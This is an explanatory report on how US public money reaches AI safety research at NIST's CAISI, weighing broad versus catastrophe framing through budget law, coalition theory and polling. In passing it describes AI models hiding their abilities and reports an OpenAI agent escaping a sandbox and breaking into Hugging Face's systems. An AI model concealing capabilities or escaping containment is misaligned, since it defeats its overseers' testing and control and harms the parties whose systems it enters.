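# Do AI safety programs need broad political labels to win public money?

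## What is big-tent framing, and how does public money reach AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The harms range from faulty decisions about loans or medical care to disasters in which an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its operators' control. Governments pay for some of this research. The main US body for it is a testing center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs federal laboratories and helps write technical standards. The center was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. This report uses CAISI for all three periods.

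Many of the people who campaign for this spending care mostly about preventing disasters. They can ask for a small program whose stated purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe, or for a larger one under a label such as "trustworthy AI" or "innovation". Legislators with different worries can also vote for the larger program, but it will spend part of its budget on those worries. Suppose the choice is between $10 million, all for catastrophe research, and $100 million, a fifth of which goes to that research. The larger program buys twice as much catastrophe research, as long as the share stays at a fifth. Supporters of broad labels usually add that Congress would give nothing to a program openly focused on catastrophe, in which case even a small fraction of the larger one is a gain.

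### One project, three descriptions

Big-tent framing means presenting a program under a label broad enough for groups with different aims to support it. Catastrophe framing means openly justifying the program as a way to prevent mass death, loss of human control or a comparable disaster. Security framing means justifying it as a response to threats to the nation, such as cyberattacks, weapons or foreign rivals.

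Take a project to build tests that detect whether an AI model is hiding some of its abilities. Its backers could describe it in any of these ways (the sentences are invented):

- Big tent: "Better measurement of AI systems will help American firms, hospitals and schools adopt AI they can trust."
- Catastrophe: "An AI system that conceals its abilities could escape human control and kill a great many people, and nobody can yet reliably detect one."
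- Security: "Government agencies need to know that a hostile state has not hidden a cyberweapon inside the AI models they use."

The researchers would run the same experiments in all three cases, at least in the first year. The description affects who signs on and, later, what other work fits under it. A buying guide for hospital software fits under the first sentence but would look odd under the other two.

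Real budget documents mix the three framings. In *NIST Budget Update*, from June 2026, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) justified a larger CAISI first by AI innovation and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and then by testing for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. An engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe, but the document treats it as one security threat among several and does not mention loss of human control. A framing therefore describes the reason someone gives for the work and is weak evidence about the work itself.

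Members of Congress do the same with NIST as a whole. A summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority justified the agency's fiscal 2026 funding on the grounds of US leadership in fields such as quantum information science and AI. An earlier Senate Appropriations Committee summary, which criticized the president's proposed cuts, gave a list that began with carbon dioxide removal and also included AI and cybersecurity. The House Appropriations Committee listed investment in AI as a way to counter China. A legislator could support the AI spending for any one of these reasons without accepting the others.

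### From the president's request to a research budget

US fiscal 2026 ran from October 1, 2025, to September 30, 2026. The budget process begins with the president's request, which isn't binding. NIST's money comes in a bill that also covers the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Congress enacted $82.6 billion for that whole group in fiscal 2026, according to *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. The report's figures imply that the administration had asked for about $67.4 billion.

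An authorization is a law that creates a program, or gives an existing one a legal basis, and may set a spending ceiling, but it provides no money. In June 2026 a House science panel advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI was already operating without the bill, and passing it would give the center a firmer legal basis but no additional money.

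The money comes from an appropriation. *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) defines an appropriation as legal authority to commit the government to a payment and to make that payment from the Treasury. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without one. Congress divides most annual appropriations among 12 regular bills, though it often passes several together. The fiscal 2026 bill covering NIST passed in a package of three. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the House passed the package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. President Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded. The votes are weak evidence of members' views on AI, because a member who wanted weather satellites or a local project had to vote for the same text.

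An agency's appropriation can be a single very large sum. The committees explain how they want the agency to divide it in report language, the text that accompanies the bill (often called an "explanatory statement" when the bill is the final, negotiated version). This text is not law, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, treats such legislative history as "informational and not legally binding". Agencies mostly heed it anyway because the same committees write next year's bill, and *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne 2023) describes it as affecting how agencies interpret their appropriations. But if the act itself orders an agency to follow a table in the explanatory statement, the table acquires the force of law, which Stiff calls incorporation by reference.

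When Congress misses the October deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds agencies, usually for weeks or months. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that Congress had approved one for fiscal 2027 that runs to December 11, 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that standard, formula-based continuing resolutions do not come with report language, even when they last for the rest of the year. NIST ended fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution that lasted for the rest of the year. Under that practice, a small program whose only protection is a sentence in a committee's explanatory statement does not have that sentence renewed.

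The last step is the agency's spending plan, where an advocate who has won every earlier step can still lose. The fiscal 2026 act gave the Commerce Department 45 days, until March 9, to send its plan to the appropriations committees. Gates and Szakal's slides, dated June 16, show NIST's fiscal 2026 plan as under review within the executive branch. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's critique of the administration, describes growing concern in Congress that science agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend money.

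### What NIST received in fiscal 2026

NIST's total funding rose from $1.157 billion to $1.85 billion in a year, but this did not reflect growth in standards research, because funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Gates and Szakal's table shows that $663.2 million of the total was earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to named projects, here mostly outside NIST. Large earmarks have been usual in NIST's budget lately, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026).

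The act's paragraphs on NIST, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), don't mention AI. The AI money appears in the explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's ongoing AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

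| | Fiscal 2026 | Share of NIST total |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, all accounts | $1,847.1 million | 100% |
| Earmarks | $663.2 million | 36% |
| NIST laboratory programs | $843.9 million | 46% |
| AI research and measurement | at least $55 million | 3% |
| Expansion of AI work through CAISI | at most $10 million | 0.5% |

"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST would disregard the committees' direction if it spent $54 million on AI research instead of $55 million. The "up to" $10 million for CAISI is only a maximum. In principle, NIST could spend all $55 million on AI work outside CAISI and still comply with both phrases. A press release announcing "$10 million for CAISI" would therefore present the maximum as a promise.

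CAISI does seem to have received money. Gates and Szakal put its funding at $11.0 million, which the administration wanted to raise to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The $11.0 million is $1 million above the $10 million ceiling. The most likely explanation is that the $10 million was for expansion and CAISI also had some base funding, but the slides do not reconcile the two figures.

Even the $55 million floor does not have the force of law, because it appears only in report language. Section 4 of the act gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a conference committee's statement, which is usual for such documents. For NASA's science programs, by contrast, the act itself requires spending of "not less than the amount for each such purpose" in the statement's table, which makes every line of that table a legal minimum. In the NIST paragraphs, Congress used a similar device for earmarks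 but not for AI research, so a university with an earmarked project had a firmer claim on NIST's budget than the federal government's AI testing center did.

Programs have some protection against later cuts. Under section 505 of the act, an agency that shifts money between programs must give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice if the shift cuts a program by 5 percent, or $500,000 for a $10 million program. According to Federal Budget IQ, the explanatory statement also requires the committees' approval. In a sister bill for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* measures cuts against the agency's operating plan. If NIST's committees do the same, the baseline will be at least the floor for a program that has one, but for a program with a ceiling it will be whatever amount the agency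 put in its plan.

### Four places where a program can change

Different people control a program's name, its legal mandate, its budget line and what it actually funds, and a change in one does not necessarily affect the others.

An office's name is the easiest part of it to change. Section 505 requires only 30 days' notice to the committees, not a vote. After the change, staff can carry on with the same tests or a new director can drop half of them, so readers can't tell from the new name whether the work has changed.

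A mandate written into law is much harder to change, since both chambers must pass a bill and the president must sign it (or Congress must override a veto). It can also lag far behind events. When the House panel took up Obernolte's bill, CAISI already had a staff, a line in an explanatory statement and a new name, but not the statutory mandate that the bill would provide. A program can also keep an excellent mandate for years while Congress appropriates nothing for it.

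Budget lines change every year, and a program's funding can rise while its agency's total falls. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed cutting NIST's budget from $1,847.1 million to about $854 million while more than doubling funding for CAISI, the NIST center that tests AI models. NIST's total is therefore a poor guide to federal funding for AI testing.

Outsiders have the hardest time seeing what the program actually funds, which is what the advocate cared about to begin with. NIST's $55 million floor covers "ongoing" work, so the agency can meet part of it with projects it was already running. The phrase "AI research and measurement science" applies equally to tests for dangerous abilities and a benchmark for factory robots. The opening pages of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill,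 2027* are broader still, listing AI alongside weather and climate research as one of several fields that serve American competitiveness.

### Measuring what a broad label does to a program

The relevant share of a program is the fraction of its spending that serves the aim of its first advocates. Dilution is a fall in that share. If a program spends $8 million of its $10 million budget on preventing catastrophe, and some years later spends $20 million of $100 million on it, the relevant share has dropped from 80 percent to 20 percent. Despite this heavy dilution, spending on the advocates' original aim is two and a half times what it was. Dilution alone therefore doesn't show that they made a bad bargain.

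Estimating the relevant share requires looking at grants, contracts, published tests and staff time, because budget tables only give bounds. If the $10 million for CAISI comes out of the $55 million, as the wording suggests, CAISI's expansion makes up between zero and 18 percent of the AI floor. That range doesn't show how much of CAISI's own work concerns catastrophe, or how much useful work goes on elsewhere in NIST. The estimate also depends on what counts as relevant, and two careful people could look at the same list of projects and put the share at 30 percent and at 70 percent. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen surely counts. Assessing how well Chinese models perform might count if the assessment covers dangerous abilities, but mostly doesn't if its purpose is to help American firms sell more.

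Showing dilution requires measuring the relevant share at two dates, using the same rule for what counts. A change in the program's name between those dates is a reason to check for dilution, but neither that nor a change in how officials talk about the program can replace the second measurement.

Survival means that a program, or a recognizable successor, keeps its funding after control of government passes to the other party. The evidence is appropriations and spending records from before and after such a change. Ten years of steady money under one party is encouraging but doesn't test survival. Judging whether a successor is recognizable takes care, because a new administration may close an office and move its staff and projects to another, or keep the office and dismiss the staff. A program can also survive with a relevant share of zero, which an advocate worried about catastrophe would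 have to count as a loss even though the program's funding continued.

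## Why might a broad label be needed to win an appropriation?

The case for big-tent framing rests on four premises:

- Congress won't fund AI safety research unless members of both parties support the money.
- Advocates who talk openly about catastrophe can't get that support.
- Advocates who use a broad label can get it.
- A program that spends only part of its budget on preventing catastrophe is better than no program.

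Anyone who accepts all four claims should use the broad label. If one party could supply the money alone, advocates would only need to learn what that party's members want to hear. If advocates could win even a small budget by talking openly about catastrophe, they would have to choose between two programs, which is much harder than choosing between a program and nothing.

### Does the money need both parties?

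An AI safety program almost certainly needs a broad political label to win an appropriation in the Senate. Opponents there can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Republicans had 53 seats when the Senate took up the fiscal 2026 spending package, so they could not reach 60 on their own. The House decides by simple majority, so the majority party can get a bill through the Appropriations Committee by itself.

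The committee votes listed in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, an online appropriations tracker, fit this difference. In September 2025 the House committee voted only 34 to 28 to approve its own version of the bill that funds NIST. The Senate committee had approved its version in July by 19 to 10, and since Republicans held 15 of its 29 seats, at least four of those votes came from Democrats. Negotiators then wrote a joint text, which passed as part of the package by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. The House committee's vote on the fiscal 2027 bill was again close, at 32 to 28.

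The majority party can pass some spending without meeting the Senate's threshold by using a procedure called budget reconciliation. But Congress uses it irregularly, so a testing center can't plan next year's salaries around it.

So the bill needs both parties, but it's less clear whether the AI money in it does. MacKenzie's press release for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who took the new funding as proof that both parties were prioritizing American leadership on AI. The vote doesn't support that conclusion. NIST's $55 million for AI research was about $1 of every $1,500 in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill alone, and the House voted on January 8, three days after negotiators released the text. Hardly any of the 397 members who voted yes can have done so because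 of the AI money, and it's doubtful that any of the 28 who voted no did so because of it.

### Who has to agree to the AI money?

A handful of people decide whether an explanatory statement mentions AI: the chairs of the appropriations committees and subcommittees, the senior members from the other party, and their staff. When Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked the House for more NIST money in April 2026, they addressed their letter to four of these people, the Republicans Tom Cole and Hal Rogers and the Democrats Rosa DeLauro and Grace Meng.

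One of these people has to want the sentence, and the others have to let it through. That is much easier than persuading a majority of Congress. Advocates who want to talk about catastrophe could succeed with the support of a single worried chair, but any chair they annoy could block the sentence.

A presidential veto is the least of the dangers, because the president would have to reject the whole package, and both chambers passed this one with more than the two-thirds needed to override. Quiet opposition is easier. An appropriator can strike a sentence during negotiations, a member can offer an amendment that moves the money elsewhere, and officials can leave the program out of next year's request. Advocates therefore need a label that gives none of these people a reason to act. "AI research and measurement science" works well because it is unlikely to anger anyone.

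A broad label avoids opposition by being dull, but a narrow label can be dull too. "Evaluation of hazardous capabilities in advanced models" might pass just as quietly, and would leave an agency less room to spend the money on factory robots. Defenders of broad labels can answer that a dull, narrow label also fails to attract supporters, and a program needs supporters to ask for the money.

### Would an open appeal to catastrophe fail?

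Members of Congress like spending they can take credit for. Schickler's *Disjointed Pluralism* (2001), a history of how Congress has changed its rules and committees, reviews research that goes back to political scientist David Mayhew's 1974 book *Congress: The Electoral Connection*. Mayhew argued that members' wish to win reelection explains most of how Congress is organized. Local projects are their most common way to claim credit with voters. A member can show voters a new laboratory but not an AI disaster that was prevented.

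Talk of catastrophe also faces organized criticism. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) described a feud between "doomers", who fear that uncontrollable AI could destroy humanity, and "ethicists", who work on present harms such as surveillance and the conditions of data workers. Many ethicists dismissed the talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by AI companies to distract from their products. Technology companies and investors argued that safety rules of any kind would slow innovation and give China the lead. An advocate who opens by warning of extinction invites both criticisms, and loses ethicists who might have signed a letter about better testing.

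But in the same article, Arnold and Toner judged that by August 2024 corporate boards and senior federal officials were taking fears of catastrophe seriously, and that the public agreed that AI poses serious risks. Mayhew's theory is consistent with this too, because members of Congress also win votes by taking positions on popular issues, even if nothing comes of them.

The larger weakness in the premise is that there are few failed requests to learn from. If the groups that lobby for NIST leave catastrophe out of their requests, NIST's budget history can't show that appropriators would have refused requests that mentioned it. The omission is some evidence that they would have, since lobbyists have good reason to know what appropriators dislike, but the groups may also be copying one another. Experiments that compare different messages test the premise more directly.

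The argument for a broad label can hold even if an open request for catastrophe research has some chance of success. Suppose a broad label has an 80 percent chance of producing a program that spends $5 million on that research, or $4 million on average. An open request for $10 million, all of it for the research, would yield less on average if its chance of success were below 40 percent. Finding one senator who worries about extinction therefore isn't enough to refute the argument.

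### Why can one proposal attract people who disagree?

Political scientists have studied how a single idea can win over groups with different aims, mostly on subjects far from AI. In 2016 Béland and Cox called such ideas "coalition magnets" and gave sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity as examples. In their account, the idea has to be polysemic, meaning that people can interpret it in different ways, but someone who wants a particular policy also has to take it up and show each group what it stands to gain. Influential people then adopt the idea and make it respectable, and groups that had been opponents, or had never cared, end up on the same side.

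A label is a magnet, rather than just a popular slogan, if it brings in supporters who would otherwise have opposed or ignored the program.

Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, looked for that pattern in four countries that were late to expand public childcare. They read parliamentary debates, government reports and speeches to see how reformers justified the spending. In Germany and South Korea, reformers presented childcare as the answer to several threats to the country's economic and social future, and conservatives who might have defended traditional gender roles went along. In Japan, reformers justified the spending mainly by the low birth rate. In England, they tied childcare to various government priorities that nobody combined into one account of the problem.

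Enrollment of children under three rose from 17 percent to 38 percent in Germany between 2005 and 2018, and from 38 percent to 63 percent in Korea between 2010 and 2018. In England it barely changed, from 37 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2017. Japan fits the theory less well, since enrollment doubled from 16 percent to 32 percent despite the narrow justification. Four countries are limited evidence, especially when the researchers already know the outcomes. Still, the English case is a warning against justifying a budget request with every possible reason.

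The same word can also succeed in one setting and fail in another. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello compared two European Commission slogans in *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*. "Europe of Knowledge" helped persuade national governments to cooperate on education. "Solidarity" failed to unite the same governments behind a new system for distributing asylum seekers, although Béland and Cox had used it as an example of a successful magnet. It drew attention to the EU's southern border, but governments distrusted what the Commission would mean by it in practice.

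Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello attribute the difference to trust and to the way the governments worked together, and they offer the two cases more as illustrations than as a test. A simpler possible explanation is that the asylum plan would have required some governments to take in people they didn't want, which no slogan could hide for long. Funding a testing laboratory is closer to the education case because the cost falls on taxpayers in general. A broad label should therefore do more for an AI budget than for AI regulation, where particular companies would know that they bear the cost.

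In Schickler's account of Congress, a "common carrier" is a proposal that several groups support because each expects it to serve a different interest. Liberal Democrats hoped the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 would limit the power of the conservative Democrats who chaired committees, while junior Republicans hoped it would give ordinary members more of a role. These goals weren't fully compatible in the long run, but one bill could serve both for a time. A member has to put such a package together, and often gains something personally, such as the chairmanship of a new committee. If this applies to AI funding, a broad label will achieve little unless a member of the right committee has personal reasons to champion it.

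Schickler is gloomier about what follows, because supporters who want different things build institutions that seldom serve any one aim well and may lack the part that mattered most to the people who started the effort. In 1946, reformers who wanted to strengthen Congress against the president proposed stronger committees, along with new party bodies and a central budget process to coordinate the committees' work. Other members shared the general aim but wanted to protect the committees' independence, so Congress strengthened the committees and left out the coordination. This mainly created rival power centers, with unclear effects on the power of Congress as a whole.

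The same could happen to an AI program if everyone agreed to keep the benchmarks that help companies sell their products and someone dropped the tests for dangerous abilities. This is an analogy, because Schickler studied rules, committees and leadership posts, not budgets. If anything, budgets should be less stable, since supporters can reopen the bargain every year.

### Agreeing on a label and agreeing on a purchase

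Legal theory suggests a nearly opposite way to get people with different principles to cooperate. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any deep principle. When an abstraction divides them, they look for agreement on something more specific. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, compared this with agreement on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech", which people can all endorse while disagreeing about what it requires. Abstract phrases help people write a constitution, but people need to agree on particular rules and practices to live under one.

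People can agree on an abstract phrase such as "trustworthy AI" without agreeing on what to buy. This can produce a wide coalition, but its members fall out as soon as somebody has to decide how to spend the money. A wide coalition can also form around a specific instruction, such as spending $10 million on testing whether AI models can help someone make a pathogen, and its supporters could hold a dozen different reasons for it. Because they have already agreed on what to buy, they tend to fall out later, when the technology changes and the purchase no longer suits all of them.

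Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted scholars who worry about near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about long-term ones, including threats to humanity's survival. They thought the two groups could set aside their differences when a practical problem is urgent and the dispute looks unlikely to end soon. Rules for military AI were one of their examples. People who worry about present weapons and people who worry about future ones can support the same rule.

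Stix and Maas also drew on history. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s continued to largely agree on concrete policy goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers had a public quarrel in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature and, Stix and Maas argue, lost them a chance to influence policy. A few chosen cases can't establish that unity usually helps, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they are assuming a united front has more influence. A much larger study gives that assumption only partial support. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* describes seven years of research on more than 1,700 coalitions in American social and economic justice campaigns, from which its author concluded that only certain kinds of coalition systematically succeed.

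Stix and Maas expected several problems. Allies who have never examined their disagreement don't know where it starts, so their agreement can collapse without warning over a new question. Allies who settle early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led them all to prefer another. Stix and Maas worried most about agreements that stay vague. They contrasted the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names its safety tests and could be carried out. People who unite behind the principle stop arguing about their real differences but get no policy.

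This is a problem for big-tent framing, because a broad label is attractive precisely when it is vague. Arnold and Toner suggest a way around this with specific measures that doomers and ethicists could each want for their own reasons, including more expertise inside government, independent audits of AI companies and a public system for recording AI incidents. Their strongest example is measurement science. As of 2024, tests of AI systems were crude and easy to manipulate, and companies could pick whichever results made their products look good. Testing whether a model discriminates against job applicants requires better methods, as does testing whether it could help build a weapon.

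The coalition's members share an interest only up to a point. All of them can use a statistician's work on how to compare two models, but a set of questions about pathogens is useless for studying hiring. With a budget of about $10 million, somebody has to decide which tests to build first, and a coalition that formed around "measurement" has no agreed answer.

### What did the April 2026 letter ask for?

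The letter on NIST funding is a good example of how a coalition handles this. Its signatories included AI safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organization behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute, which work on consumer and digital rights, also signed, along with the business software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University, the center-left think tank Third Way and two trade associations.

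The signatories argued that NIST's AI work would keep the United States ahead in the technology, help American firms compete and build public trust. They used the word "innovation" six times, not counting CAISI's name, and tied their request to the administration's AI Action Plan. The word "safety" appears only in the name of a signatory. They came closest to discussing danger when they mentioned measuring AI's "potential risks" and safeguarding the public from harm, but they did not mention catastrophe or loss of human control.

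The signatories did not mention bias either, so the digital rights groups left out their usual reasons, as the safety groups did. More surprisingly, they did not mention China, even though the House Appropriations Committee had presented investment in AI as a way to counter it. Perhaps some of them dislike talk of a race with China. The letter contains only reasons that all 26 organizations could endorse.

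The drafters seem to have chosen some phrases because they can carry several meanings. The signatories called technical standards and test methods prerequisites for "an effective federal AI governance framework". A trade association can take that to mean one light set of national rules in place of many state ones, and a consumer group can take it to mean strongly enforced national rules.

Béland and Cox's test is whether the letter attracted unlikely supporters. The business signatures are fairly weak evidence that it did. Arnold and Toner noted in 2024 that public investment in AI technology is the one government action the industry always likes, and NIST's standards are mostly voluntary, so Workday had little reason to object. The digital rights groups' signatures are more striking because they appeared beside that of the Center for AI Safety's political arm, less than two years after Arnold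 and Toner described the feud between the two camps.

The request is only partly concrete by the standard of Stix and Maas's advice. It names the agency and the center that should get the money, but it gives no figure for the increase and doesn't specify any test that CAISI should run. The signatories summed up their aim as "responsible AI innovation", which is very close to the phrase that Stix and Maas picked as an example of a principle too vague to act on.

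The coalition was also imprecise about existing funding. The letter describes $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, but that sum was a maximum. MacKenzie's January press release contains the opposite error, listing "up to" $55 million for NIST's AI research when that sum was a minimum.

The public record doesn't show whether such letters work. The House subcommittee approved its fiscal 2027 bill nine days after the date on this letter, which left little time for the letter to affect the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation had organized a similar letter the year before, with about two dozen signatories, and NIST's total budget then rose sharply, though funding for its own laboratory programs fell. No one sent a shorter letter from the safety groups alone that mentioned catastrophe in its first line, so it's unclear whether one would have produced the same $10 million for CAISI or nothing.

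### Is diluted money better than none?

People who worry mainly about catastrophe would benefit if any of the increase the signatories want reached the work they care about. They might benefit even if none did at first, because a general testing laboratory trains people who could later test for dangerous abilities. The serious objection is that a broad program can replace a narrow one. Legislators who have paid for "AI measurement" may feel that they have dealt with AI risk, and Stix and Maas's worry about settling too early applies to budgets as much as to policies. Supporters of the broad label can reply that no narrow program is available and that appropriations are decided every year. That is a good reply as long as the advocates come back and ask for something narrower.

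Experience in public health suggests that a broad label is not enough on its own. "One Health" is the idea that human, animal and environmental health depend on one another, and many governments have adopted it in their plans against antibiotic resistance. *Exploring the One Health Perspective in Sweden's Policies for Containing Antibiotic Resistance* describes a comparison in which Australian policies invoked the idea more than British ones did, but Australia did much less to monitor antibiotic use outside human medicine. It also cites a study of 77 national plans, almost all of which addressed One Health, though countries applied the measures mainly to people. The Swedish study concludes that the concept can help put a problem on the agenda, but that a country's institutions matter more after that, and that forcing policies to fit the concept can lead governments to overlook practical ideas.

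Advocates who accept a broad label for AI funding can still ask for a specific provision under it, such as a minimum amount for testing whether models can help make biological weapons. The program would keep its broad appeal, and people who supported it for other reasons would know what they had agreed to fund. The fiscal 2026 language on NIST's AI research and CAISI's expansion set no minimum amount for any particular kind of test.

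## Do warnings of catastrophe persuade voters and legislators?

Warnings of catastrophe make voters somewhat more worried about AI, but they are among the least effective ways to get voters to act. Some legislators in both American parties now use such warnings openly. Nobody has tested whether they help or hurt a request for public money, because researchers have mostly measured concern and willingness to protest, and the best-known bills about catastrophe were mainly about regulation.

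### What do voters already believe?

About eight in ten American adults say that keeping AI under human control is an extremely or very important priority for their government, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 people in late September. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Yet congressional committees and lobbyists usually justify NIST's AI money by citing innovation and competition with China. If appropriators simply followed the polls, advocates would have little reason to avoid the subject of control.

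"Human control" is a vague phrase, though, and some people may have taken it to mean a doctor checking a diagnosis. Questions that mention humanity's future are clearer. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said AI will threaten humanity's future. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

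People agree with warnings about extinction from AI much more readily than they think of the risk unprompted. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites that figure alongside a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent of whom agreed. For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), researchers asked British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. An estimated 9 percent would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

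Wiblin (2026) argued in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities want AI developed more carefully but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. That may be changing, as more than half of American voters considered AI a major issue in midterm polling, according to a congressional press release cited by Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

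The parties differ less over AI than over most subjects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become strongly polarizing. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI.

AI's present harms can divide voters more than the risk of losing control of it does. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of employed Americans, 50 percent of Democrats but only 32 percent of Republicans worried about losing work to AI. AP-NORC found a wider party gap on environmental harm than on loss of human control. Advocates who replace warnings of extinction with warnings about data centers' environmental effects may therefore make their message more partisan.

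### Does reading about catastrophe change minds?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and methods. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

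The catastrophe headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small and uncertain. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third experiment, and the rise on that scale was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after they adjusted for testing many hypotheses. They also acknowledged that the "capability" question may not have separated how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be.

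The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as many critics of AI say it does. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. Participants also still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes.

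As far as public opinion goes, this should reassure digital rights groups that are unsure whether to sign a letter mentioning extinction. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A small budget may not cover work on both bias and extinction, even though people can worry about both at once.

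### Does it make people act?

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomized trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

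The scores rank the messages and show a wide gap between the top and bottom. They are not percentages of people, and they don't show that the extinction message had no effect. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing a petition during a survey takes little effort. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its proposal for message-testing money, Social Change Lab itself listed the possibility that messages effective in a controlled setting would fail outside it.

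An American survey of 1,063 people in October 2025 gave a similar ranking (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). It tested 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

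A forced ranking can't show that a message fails, because one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had prompted people to call their representatives. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could strongly affect its average. A line about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, and the theme's other two messages averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues work mostly in campaigning and policy organizations, and they used the test to support a strategy they were recommending. None of this makes the result wrong, and it agrees with the larger British trial.

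The difference by party is more relevant to a funding campaign. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. They did modestly well with conservatives, while messages about an AI system out of control did badly with almost everyone. It is therefore too broad to say that catastrophe framing fails, since an AI-assisted biological attack could kill as many people as an AI system out of control.

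Both tests also came before July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message research company Engagious, gives some idea of what the incident changed. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

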